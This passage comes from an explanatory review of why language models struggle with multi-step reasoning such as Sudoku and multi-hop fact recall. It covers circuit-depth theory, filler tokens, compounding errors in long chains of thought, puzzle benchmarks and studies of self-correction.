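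The last two rows assume a small change to how standard transformers rescale numbers between layers. Generalised Sudoku is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, even the number of written steps in the last row is not enough to solve grids of every size.

Feng's and Li's groups also trained small transformers. Feng's networks failed when trained to give the answer directly, but learned to solve the problems when trained on worked solutions. Li's group found that a chain of thought helped most in networks with few layers, as the theory predicts. The gains in everyday use follow a similar pattern. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that a chain of thought brought large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, answering directly was almost as accurate as writing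 out the working, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

### Why the proofs set no limit for a 9 by 9 grid

Like NP-completeness, the impossibility results concern problems whose size has no limit. There are only finitely many 9 by 9 Sudokus, so some fixed circuit solves them all, even if it has to store a huge table of answers. The proofs also don't specify the size at which a given network must fail, and that size could be enormous. If a network needed two layers for each round of combining rearrangements, 60 layers would in principle be enough to follow about a billion rearrangements, so the TC<sup>0</sup> limit doesn't explain why a model loses track of the ball after twenty.

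Sudoku probably allows fewer shortcuts of this kind. You can combine two rearrangements of the cups into one without knowing where the ball is, but in Sudoku you usually need to place one digit before you can deduce the next. Theorists know no general way to compress constraint propagation into a few rounds, although a network might recognise a pattern on a particular 9 by 9 grid that replaces several steps.

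The theorems also describe what a network with suitable weights could compute, but training may never find those weights. This caveat applies to the positive results too. A transformer can be as capable as an ordinary computer if the number of steps it writes grows as a power of the input's length, but only if it writes every step correctly.

### A small model trained to fill in Sudokus

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a model's answers to Sudoku puzzles can get worse as blanks are added, when the model doesn't write down its working. The experiment tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters, on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard 9 by 9 puzzles. The model received each grid as a string of 81 characters, with 0 for a blank, and had to reply with only the 81 digits of the solution. Its training examples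 contained no reasoning.

Davis and colleagues trained seven copies of the model, each on 1,000 puzzles. They trained one copy on the original puzzles. For the other six, they removed 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 digits at random from the solved grids. They then tested each copy on 256 new puzzles of the kind it was trained on, with 32 attempts per puzzle. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the accuracy per blank that would produce the first-try score if the model copied the given digits correctly and its mistakes were independent.

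| Blank cells | Right on the first try | Right at least once in 32 tries | Implied accuracy per blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 91.8% | 95.8% |
| 8 | 78.6% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| 16 | 55.9% | 71.9% | 96.4% |
| 32 | 8.7% | 16.4% | 92.7% |
| 45 to 64 (natural puzzles) | 0.0% | 0.0% | |

Up to 16 blanks, most of the decline comes from having more chances to go wrong, because the implied accuracy per blank hardly changes. At 32 blanks, the individual cells also become harder. Repeated attempts helped only moderately. With 16 blanks, the model failed all 32 tries on 28% of the puzzles, so it was failing consistently on particular grids, not just by chance.

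However, the model solved none of the natural puzzles in 8,192 attempts. These puzzles have about 56 blanks on average, and an accuracy of 92.7% per blank would still solve 1.4% of such grids, or over a hundred of the attempts. Bad formatting doesn't explain the failure. By the end of training, 55% of the model's replies were not in the form of one 81-digit string, but partway through training only 0.6% had this fault, and the model didn't solve any puzzles then either.

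The way the blanks were chosen explains this. When a few digits are missing at random, the remaining digits are usually enough to determine each blank directly. By a rough calculation, the filled cells in a blank's row, column and box rule out all eight wrong digits for about 97% of the blanks when 8 are missing, 85% when 16 are missing and 42% when 32 are missing. A model can fill in these cells independently, in the same few layers. Sudoku-Extreme instead contains puzzles selected because they require long chains of deduction, in which most cells depend on others that the solver hasn't filled in yet. Many of those other cells also come later in the grid, as in the 4 by 4 example.

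The comparison is slightly flawed because removing 32 digits at random can leave a grid with more than one solution, and Davis and colleagues accepted only the original one. A perfect solver would therefore have been marked wrong on some of these puzzles, but on far fewer than nine out of ten.

The experiment doesn't show whether the small model had too few layers or just didn't learn to use them. Davis and colleagues trained each copy once, on only 1,000 puzzles. That can be enough for a different kind of network. One that reuses its layers and searches, with about a thousandth of the parameters, solved 96.5% of the natural puzzles after training on 1,000 of them. The result also doesn't carry over to the largest language models, which have many more parameters, usually more layers, and far more training in reasoning.

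### Combining remembered facts

For large models, the most direct measurements come from questions that chain several facts together. For example, answering "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two steps, or hops. The model has to recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. If it must name the element immediately, it has to work out the age internally.

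A right answer is evidence that a model reasoned in two steps only if the model couldn't have memorised or guessed it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. They had the same number of layers in both cases, so a lack of layers alone can't explain the failure. How and when a model learned a fact evidently affects whether it can use that fact in the middle of a chain.

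Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, combined real facts that were unlikely to appear together in training, and made sure that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. In some runs, Greenblatt also added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

| Model and setting | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
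| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |

The older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of Gemini's reply so that it would answer immediately, and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

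Another of Greenblatt's tests comes close to separating length from depth. Models had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the age at which someone died and the number of symphonies someone else composed. They can recall both numbers at the same time. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of these sums right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 86%. Their scores dropped to 36% and 7% when they had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. These models would rarely get this extra step wrong on its own, but they can't begin it until they have the sum.

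In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle with such questions, and set two of them as a test for 2026. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The other asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never answered it correctly.

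Recalling a fact seems to use more of the network than following a link in the text. Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts needed for each hop, so that it only had to match entries. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables several times, the model followed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. Yet it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to remember the facts. The number of hops a model can follow without writing down its steps therefore depends on what each hop requires.

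### Filler tokens

Filler tokens can separate the two benefits of a chain of thought, more computation and a place to store results. A row of dots or numbers supplied in advance adds positions at which the network can compute, but it stores no results. Each filler position has the same layers as every other, so filler widens the computation without making it noticeably deeper. A model with filler stays within TC<sup>0</sup> as long as the amount of filler grows only as a power of the input's length, because adding filler only makes the input longer.

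Extra width may still help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler can match a chain of thought on certain tasks if a model is trained to use it. Without such training, models of the time such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics tests with filler than with a direct answer.

Filler does help more recent models, as Greenblatt's table shows. It nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions, even though each hop depends on the one before. Filler adds no layers, so the model must have been failing some questions that it had enough layers to answer. The extra positions may give it more chances to recall the first fact early enough to use it. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

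Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found gains from filler in open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters that they had not trained to use it. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, accuracy rose by up to 12.4 percentage points in the smallest model and by much less in the larger ones. Greenblatt saw the biggest gains in the most capable models, which seems to contradict this result. However, the 12.4 points are the best result from many combinations of filler type and amount, so they overstate what a user could expect, and most of the questions test knowledge more than chains of inference. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, almost every model's accuracy fell to between 20% and 30%, about the same as guessing among four options.

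### GPT-6 Astra

The newest measurements, from autumn 2026, are in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which reports 37 tests in which GPT-6 Astra had to begin its reply with the final answer. OpenAI's system recorded no hidden reasoning tokens. Results on multi-step tasks varied widely.

| Task, answered without working | Correct |
|---|---|
| Following up to 10 links in a list | 100% |
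| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 70% |
| Logic puzzles from Puzzle Baron | 35% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| KenKen, a number-grid puzzle with sums | 15% |

The Sudoku score comes from a part of the test where each answer is a single token, so it does not measure how often Astra solved whole grids. If the questions ask for one digit of a 9 by 9 grid, guessing would get 11% right. The score is therefore not comparable with the same model's result from October 2026, when it could write out its reasoning and solved 68% of very hard Sudokus.

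The tests are also used to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. Across all the tasks, Astra's estimated time horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour. That range is uncertain because Astra did so well on the existing tests that the estimate relies on ten imaginary harder ones, on which it is assumed to score zero. The estimate for Sudoku alone doesn't rely on imaginary tests and is only about a minute and a half.

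One reason a model could follow ten links perfectly and still fail at Sudoku is that a chain of links has a shortcut like the one for the cups. If the model works out which entry is one link away from every entry in the list, then two, then four, then eight, four rounds are enough to follow ten links. Each link also identifies the next entry to look up. In a Sudoku, a single deduction may combine digits from up to twenty cells, and the solver first has to find a cell where a deduction is possible. Nobody has examined Astra's network to see whether it uses the shortcut.

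Adding 10 filler tokens raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by 2 points. The gain was 9.5 points with 100 tokens and 12.4 with 500, after which it levelled off. But on another test, 10 filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points. The published filler results don't include Sudoku.

Astra can also combine more remembered facts than earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* puts its limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The post suggests this may be because Astra runs the same layers more than once before it writes a token, giving it several chances to recall a fact. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* likewise reports that the model uses "recurrent depth", though Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language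 models, treats such accounts as rumours. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with a deeper design but the cause of the improvement unclear. If the reports are right, Astra's computation is deeper than a single pass through its layers, even when it writes no working. Any fixed number of repeats would still leave it within TC<sup>0</sup>, but a model that repeated its layers more often on longer problems would go beyond that limit without writing anything down.

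## Why do long written chains of reasoning go wrong?

A model that writes out its reasoning can take as many steps as it needs, but any step may be wrong. If the model doesn't correct its mistakes, even a small error rate ruins a long chain. Models do correct some mistakes, so how far they get depends on how often they err and how often they recover. In the puzzle experiments that tested this most directly, starting down a wrong path did the most damage, and models seldom recovered from it on hard puzzles.

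### The arithmetic of accumulating error

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Right per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

The second row also describes a model that errs on 1% of steps but immediately catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors. Its chance of getting through 200 steps is 82%, compared with 13% without the corrections.

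Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement that hardly shows on a one-step test can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long. The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a gloomier conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

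*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that the formula holds only if errors are independent and the answer is right only when every step is. The second condition makes the formula too pessimistic, because reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. The formula also assumes a constant error rate, which is too optimistic. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the error rate rises with every step. If it starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, the slope used in that paper, the chance of 50 correct steps is about 16%, compared with 61% at a constant 1% error rate.

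Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model always gets 49 steps of a chain right and gets one other step right half the time, its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it gets the whole chain right only 50% of the time. A hard Sudoku may be closer to this case than to a long series of equally risky steps.

### *Faith and Fate* and the chance of recovery

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of how errors accumulate in language models. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

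They drew each solution as a graph that links every intermediate result to the results it depends on. This let them distinguish a local error, where the model makes a wrong inference from correct results, from a propagated error, where it makes a valid inference from wrong ones. In the 4 by 4 Sudoku that went wrong, the first wrong digit was a local error and the next eight were propagated errors.

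Dziri and colleagues found that propagated errors usually outnumbered local ones, and they conclude that the models could perform single steps but not combine them into a correct solution. The count alone is weak evidence for this, since one early mistake can produce many propagated errors even in a solver that combines steps correctly.

Dziri and colleagues also found correct answers with mistakes in the working. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct answers followed at least one error. They suspect that the models had memorised some of these products. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the steps were correct.

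Their mathematical argument allows for recovery. Let *ε* be the chance that a step leads off the right path and *c* the chance that a step leads back to it. If *s*<sub>*n*</sub> is the chance of being on the right path after *n* steps, then

*s*<sub>*n*</sub> = (1 − *ε* − *c*) *s*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *c*

which approaches *c*/(*c* + *ε*) as the chain grows. (Dziri and colleagues treat *c* as the most that recovery can contribute, so for them this is an upper limit.) They argue that *c* is much smaller than *ε*, because a model working from a wrong result would reach the right one only by luck. With *ε* at 1% and *c* at 0.1%, the success rate falls towards 9%.

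But a model that checks its work can recover from errors on purpose. If it has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, the success rate levels off at 91%, however long the chain. The argument that long chains must fail therefore depends on the assumption that models seldom recover. That was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it has to be tested again for reasoning models.

### Do a model's own mistakes cause more?

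Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning and had very easy steps. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

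The models got worse as they went along. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that previous total was wrong.

When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not causing their errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, and larger models were no less susceptible to this than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

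This effect makes it harder for a model to recover from a mistake, so it matters most in tasks where the model could otherwise have corrected itself. It doesn't change the chance that a chain has no mistakes, because it begins only after the first one.

Qwen3 models that could write a chain of thought did not show the effect. At turn 100, they did as well after a record of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. But the record contained only their earlier answers, not the reasoning behind them, and the models did not refer back to those answers when working on a new turn. The result therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model can ignore a mistake earlier in the same chain of thought, as it would have to when solving a Sudoku.

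In another test, the models had to add up a list of words in one reply. Without a chain of thought, even the large model DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six words. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words at a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, GPT-5 left about one error uncorrected in 10,000 steps, and Gemini about one in 540. Sinha and colleagues think failures to carry out a known plan also explain Apple's Tower of Hanoi results.

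### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that a system built from language models can avoid accumulating errors. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. The model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so on its own it would have made about a thousand mistakes.

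The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

With *p* at 99.9% and *k* at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole task has a 99.9% chance of success. The required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

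The formula assumes that the votes are independent, but some moves were much more error-prone than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce errors shared between votes, the system discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, apparently because the model had become confused.

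The model had a lot of help. The prompt contained the strategy, and a program had divided the task into single moves, so no chain of thought had to cover more than one move. Each call started with only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so earlier mistakes and long text could not interfere. The model still had to work out the position after its move, but the vote applied to that position too.

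Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly on their task. All the votes came from a model reading the same long record, so they may have contained the same mistakes.

Hard Sudokus are less suited to this method. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, and when a solver has to guess between two digits, the wrong one may look just as good. The steps are also hard to plan in advance because the next step depends on which guesses fail. Meyerson and colleagues say that their experiment tests execution, not the insight needed to find a strategy, and they leave open which problems are hard to split up this way.

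### Long chains as a symptom

Errors are more common in long chains. *Law and Order* (2026), a study of turning tax law into formal rules, found errors concentrated in the longest calculations and suggests that intermediate mistakes accumulated. But harder problems also need longer chains, so the pattern would appear even if length itself caused no errors.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates these explanations for small reasoning models, mainly on mathematics problems. Accuracy among unfinished chains fell after about 2,000 tokens, mostly because the problems still unfinished by then were harder. The model had the right answer early and then ended with a wrong one in only about 3% of chains.

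*Re²* (2026) compared 128 answers to each problem and found that longer answers to the same problem were less accurate, so difficulty doesn't explain everything. A bad start probably leads to both a longer chain and a wrong answer. When models had to continue from the beginning of an unsuccessful chain, they did worse the more of it they were given. An early mistake that the model keeps building on fits these results better than a steady accumulation of small errors.

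### Classifying the mistakes

Researchers have to read a model's written reasoning to see how it goes wrong. Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, did so for GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models of that time. They collected 274 logic puzzles in a dataset called GridPuzzle, sorted the mistakes in the models' reasoning into categories by hand, and then had a language model apply the categories on a larger scale. These categories show which mistakes are common, but a common mistake may be a result of reasoning that has already gone wrong, not the cause.

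*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an experiment to its benchmark of 900 puzzles. The puzzles are of six kinds, and all require the solver to keep track of a whole grid. In Bridges, the solver joins numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges, no bridges cross and all the islands are connected. In Undead, the solver places monsters in a grid with mirrors so that the right number are visible from each point on the edge. The best of nine models, GPT-5 mini, solved 24% of the hard puzzles, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 10%.

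DeepSeek shows its full chain of thought, so Maniparambil and colleagues had GPT-5 mini assign up to three labels to each of 750 DeepSeek attempts. Among the 455 attempts that failed, the most common label, at 76%, was giving up, but this happened only after at least 22,000 tokens, when the attempt had usually already gone wrong.

Next, the researchers gave DeepSeek partial solutions covering about the first 15% of each puzzle and had it finish them. They deliberately inserted four kinds of mistake into these partial solutions, but left them correct in a comparison group. In that group, DeepSeek solved 66.2% of the Bridges puzzles and 44.7% of the Undead puzzles. Each condition had 300 Bridges puzzles and 300 Undead puzzles.

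| Mistake | What the researchers inserted | Share of failed attempts with this label | Change on Bridges (points) | Change on Undead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committing too early | A wrong path from the first move | 32% | −20.8 | −11.3 |
| Forgetting a rule | One rule violation in the last step | 4% | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| Losing track of the grid | Errors in the last three grids, with the list of moves left correct | 18% | −7.8 (borderline) | −11.7 |
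| Repeating work | Two wrong paths, each followed by backtracking | 33% | −4.0 (not significant) | −5.7 (not significant) |

Committing too early did the most damage on Bridges puzzles. The label means staying with a provably wrong position for at least three steps, so it includes failing to backtrack. DeepSeek recovered well enough on easy puzzles that the wrong start made no difference, but its solve rate fell from 82% to 43% on medium puzzles and from 32% to 8% on hard ones.

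The drop seems unlikely to come even partly from losing a useful hint, although this mistake was the only one that replaced the whole correct start. DeepSeek solved 74% of comparable Bridges puzzles from scratch, more than it did with the hint.

Forgetting a rule did more harm on Bridges than losing track of the grid, perhaps because it is harder to detect. The model can catch a tracking error by comparing the grid with its list of moves. But when a move breaks a rule and the grid records that move correctly, the grid and the list agree, so the model can find the mistake only by checking the rules. Forgetting a rule appeared in only 4% of failed attempts, so it can't explain many of DeepSeek's failures unless the labels missed many cases. Committing too early is a better explanation because it was both common and harmful.

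The experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that repeating work is a harmless by-product of searching. Accuracy fell slightly on both puzzles, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss of a few points. They also inserted only two repetitions, while a model that repeats itself for thousands of tokens may reach its token limit or stop before finding an answer.

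The insertion experiments cover one model and two kinds of puzzle. The labels also depend on another model's judgement and on a chain of thought that may not show everything the network computed.

### Losing track of the grid or misreading it

A model can lose track of a grid because of how the text is split into tokens. When a grid is drawn in text characters, tokens often span two cells, and rows of equal width may have different numbers of tokens. Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote the same puzzles as numbers separated by commas, which keeps the cells apart. On Bridges, this raised DeepSeek's solve rate from 74% to 91% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58% to 95%, so many of the failures on that puzzle came from the format. But the change lowered DeepSeek's score on Undead from 44% to 18%, so neither format works best for every puzzle.

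In another test, a program kept the board up to date and reported facts such as how many bridges each island still needed. With this help, DeepSeek's solve rate on 50 hard Bridges puzzles went from 40% to 50%, a difference of only five puzzles. When the program applied the moves but returned only a drawing of the board, the solve rate was 26%.

From these results, Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is extracting the constraints from the grid, not reasoning with them. The format results for Bridges support their point about extraction, but their claim about reasoning goes too far. With the full set of tools, every final board was valid, yet half the puzzles remained unsolved, so DeepSeek also had trouble deciding which moves to make.

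### Recognising a dead end

A model has to notice that a line of reasoning is wrong before it can abandon it. Chen and colleagues tested this ability in *FINEREASON* with 500 partly filled 9 by 9 Sudokus. The models could write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Right about whether the grid is solvable | Unsolvable grids recognised | Right next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 6.4% | 38.8% |
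| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.4% | 3.2% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 69.2% | 87.2% | 48.8% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 81.0% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

In the first column, the two ordinary models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, because they almost always treated a grid as solvable. Nothing prompts a model with this habit to backtrack, even if it can write without a length limit.

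Gemini Thinking and o1, the two reasoning models, recognised most dead ends, but both made mistakes that would mislead a search. Over a third of the grids that Gemini Thinking called unsolvable had a solution, so it would often have abandoned a correct path. o1 made this mistake less often but missed about a quarter of the dead ends. A hard Sudoku may require many such judgements, which helps to explain why o1 solved none of the full Sudoku puzzles in a preliminary test. All the models were also less accurate on grids with more empty cells, where a solver has to look further ahead.

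In the next-move test, Chen and colleagues told the models whether the grid was solvable, so the models only had to act on that information. Most still did much better at adding a digit to a solvable grid than at backtracking from an unsolvable one. Part of this gap comes from strict scoring. The only correct way to backtrack was to remove the last digit and stop, so a model that removed it and immediately tried another digit was marked wrong, although a person solving a Sudoku would do the same. Other errors were more serious, such as going back to the wrong position.

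Training can probably improve these skills. Chen and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on both mathematics problems and puzzle positions like these, and it solved 87.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 82.3% after training on mathematics alone. In an even smaller model, the benefit grew as they increased the share of unsolvable positions in the puzzle data.

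## Can prompting, search or an outside solver close the gap?

For ordinary language models, handing a logic puzzle to an outside solver closes most of the gap, while better prompts close little of it. Reasoning models gain less from either, because they already write out and check their steps, and because translating a puzzle for a solver introduces new mistakes. A reliable outside check still helps them. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026), letting GPT-5.2 test its work with a program as it went raised its solve rate on logic puzzles from 20.2% to 56.0%.

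### Prompts alone

The simplest prompts ask a model to work step by step, or show it solved examples. One such prompt, which asked for a strategy before the answer, raised GPT-4's score on school mathematics word problems from 51% to 86% in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

Worked examples did not help GPT-4 with the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers by basic arithmetic. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. After five examples with the intermediate equations written out, GPT-4 solved 4.0% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 7.3% after examples that gave only the answer. About 60% of the attempts with written equations had already failed after the first equation. For instance, a player who begins with 4 + 9 = 13 has 10, 13 and 13 left, which cannot make 24. Because the sum is correct, checking it would not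 reveal the mistake.

Prompting also had limited success on Sudoku. *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) tested several prompts on GPT-3.5 with ten grids each of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5, using only the row and column rules. With worked examples, the model solved up to nine of the ten smallest grids but only about half of the larger ones.

A prompt can also spell out a whole procedure. In 2023 the organiser of a forum contest, *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition*, wanted the shortest prompt that would make GPT-4 multiply six-digit numbers with over 75% accuracy. GPT-4 could write a correct program to multiply large numbers, but it couldn't reliably multiply them in text. With a prompt that laid out every step, it got the right product, but a shortened version of another entrant's prompt failed. Entrants mostly reported single examples, so the results are weak evidence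 of how often the method works. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) similarly put a search procedure into the prompt for the Game of 24, so that the model could explore different equations without outside help.

These aids were not enough for harder puzzles. The *LR2Bench* prompts combined several of them, yet no model solved a 9 by 9 Sudoku. Giving the algorithm to the reasoning models Apple tested did not help them with the Tower of Hanoi. Reasoning models now do by default most of what the older prompts were meant to elicit, so those prompts matter less.

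### Asking a model to check its own answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers without outside information, a setting called intrinsic self-correction. Many researchers had hoped that such reviews would improve the answers. In the tests, each model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

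Huang and colleagues explained the gains that earlier studies had reported. Some studies had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. This raised GPT-4's score to 97.5%, but someone who already has the answers doesn't need the model. Another study had let copies of a model debate the question, but compared the debate with a majority vote among fewer responses. When Huang and colleagues gave both methods nine responses, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote scored 88.2%.

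Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's own checks with those of a program that never makes a mistake. They used 100 problems of each kind, including graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Graph colouring means colouring a set of points so that no two linked points have the same colour. Mystery Blocksworld is the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld with its actions and properties renamed.

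| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and reports the first error | Up to 25 fresh answers, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

A program can check a colouring much more easily than it can find one, because it only has to look at each link once. But when GPT-4 did the checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing links that did not exist, so the process discarded right answers and ended with worse ones.

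The last column is from a test in which GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer. On every task except Blocksworld, this worked better than reporting errors to GPT-4, so most of the benefit came from making many guesses and having a reliable way to pick out a right one. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4o on the puzzles about who lives in which house, where self-checking barely improved its score.

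### Do newer models correct themselves better?

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from models of October 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside checker, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 89.5%. Their review prompt gave the model a method for finding mistakes, which a general request to look for them does not. It listed the conditions under which each action is allowed and told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, working out the position after each.

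These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to, because Blocksworld was also the only task on which GPT-4's own checks had helped. The method helped less on a hard delivery-planning task, raising the score from 18.9% to 32.8%, and it did not help the smaller model Gemma 2 27B on Blocksworld.

A retest from June 2026 suggests that whether models improve their answers by reviewing them depends mostly on the type of task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to review their answers. On Boolean satisfiability, where a model can test its answer against each condition in turn, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected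 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong, a gain of about one point.

Sudoku resembles the satisfiability problems because its rules are explicit and a finished grid is easy to check. But Stav and colleagues compared two rounds of work with one, an unequal comparison of the kind Huang's group had criticised. They did not test whether a fresh attempt would have helped as much as a review. Still, the models' ability to leave correct answers unchanged suggests that they were actually checking them.

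*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that reasoning models also mostly correct errors in their own output as they write. Ordinary models often carried on from the error, but adding the word "Wait" to their output helped them correct it. This raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 could evidently correct the errors but often didn't look for them.

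This also explains why separately asking a model to review its answer now helps less. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains from extra correction steps in models that already correct themselves as they reason. Training can strengthen this skill further. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much better at judging their own solutions and needed fewer tokens to solve a problem.

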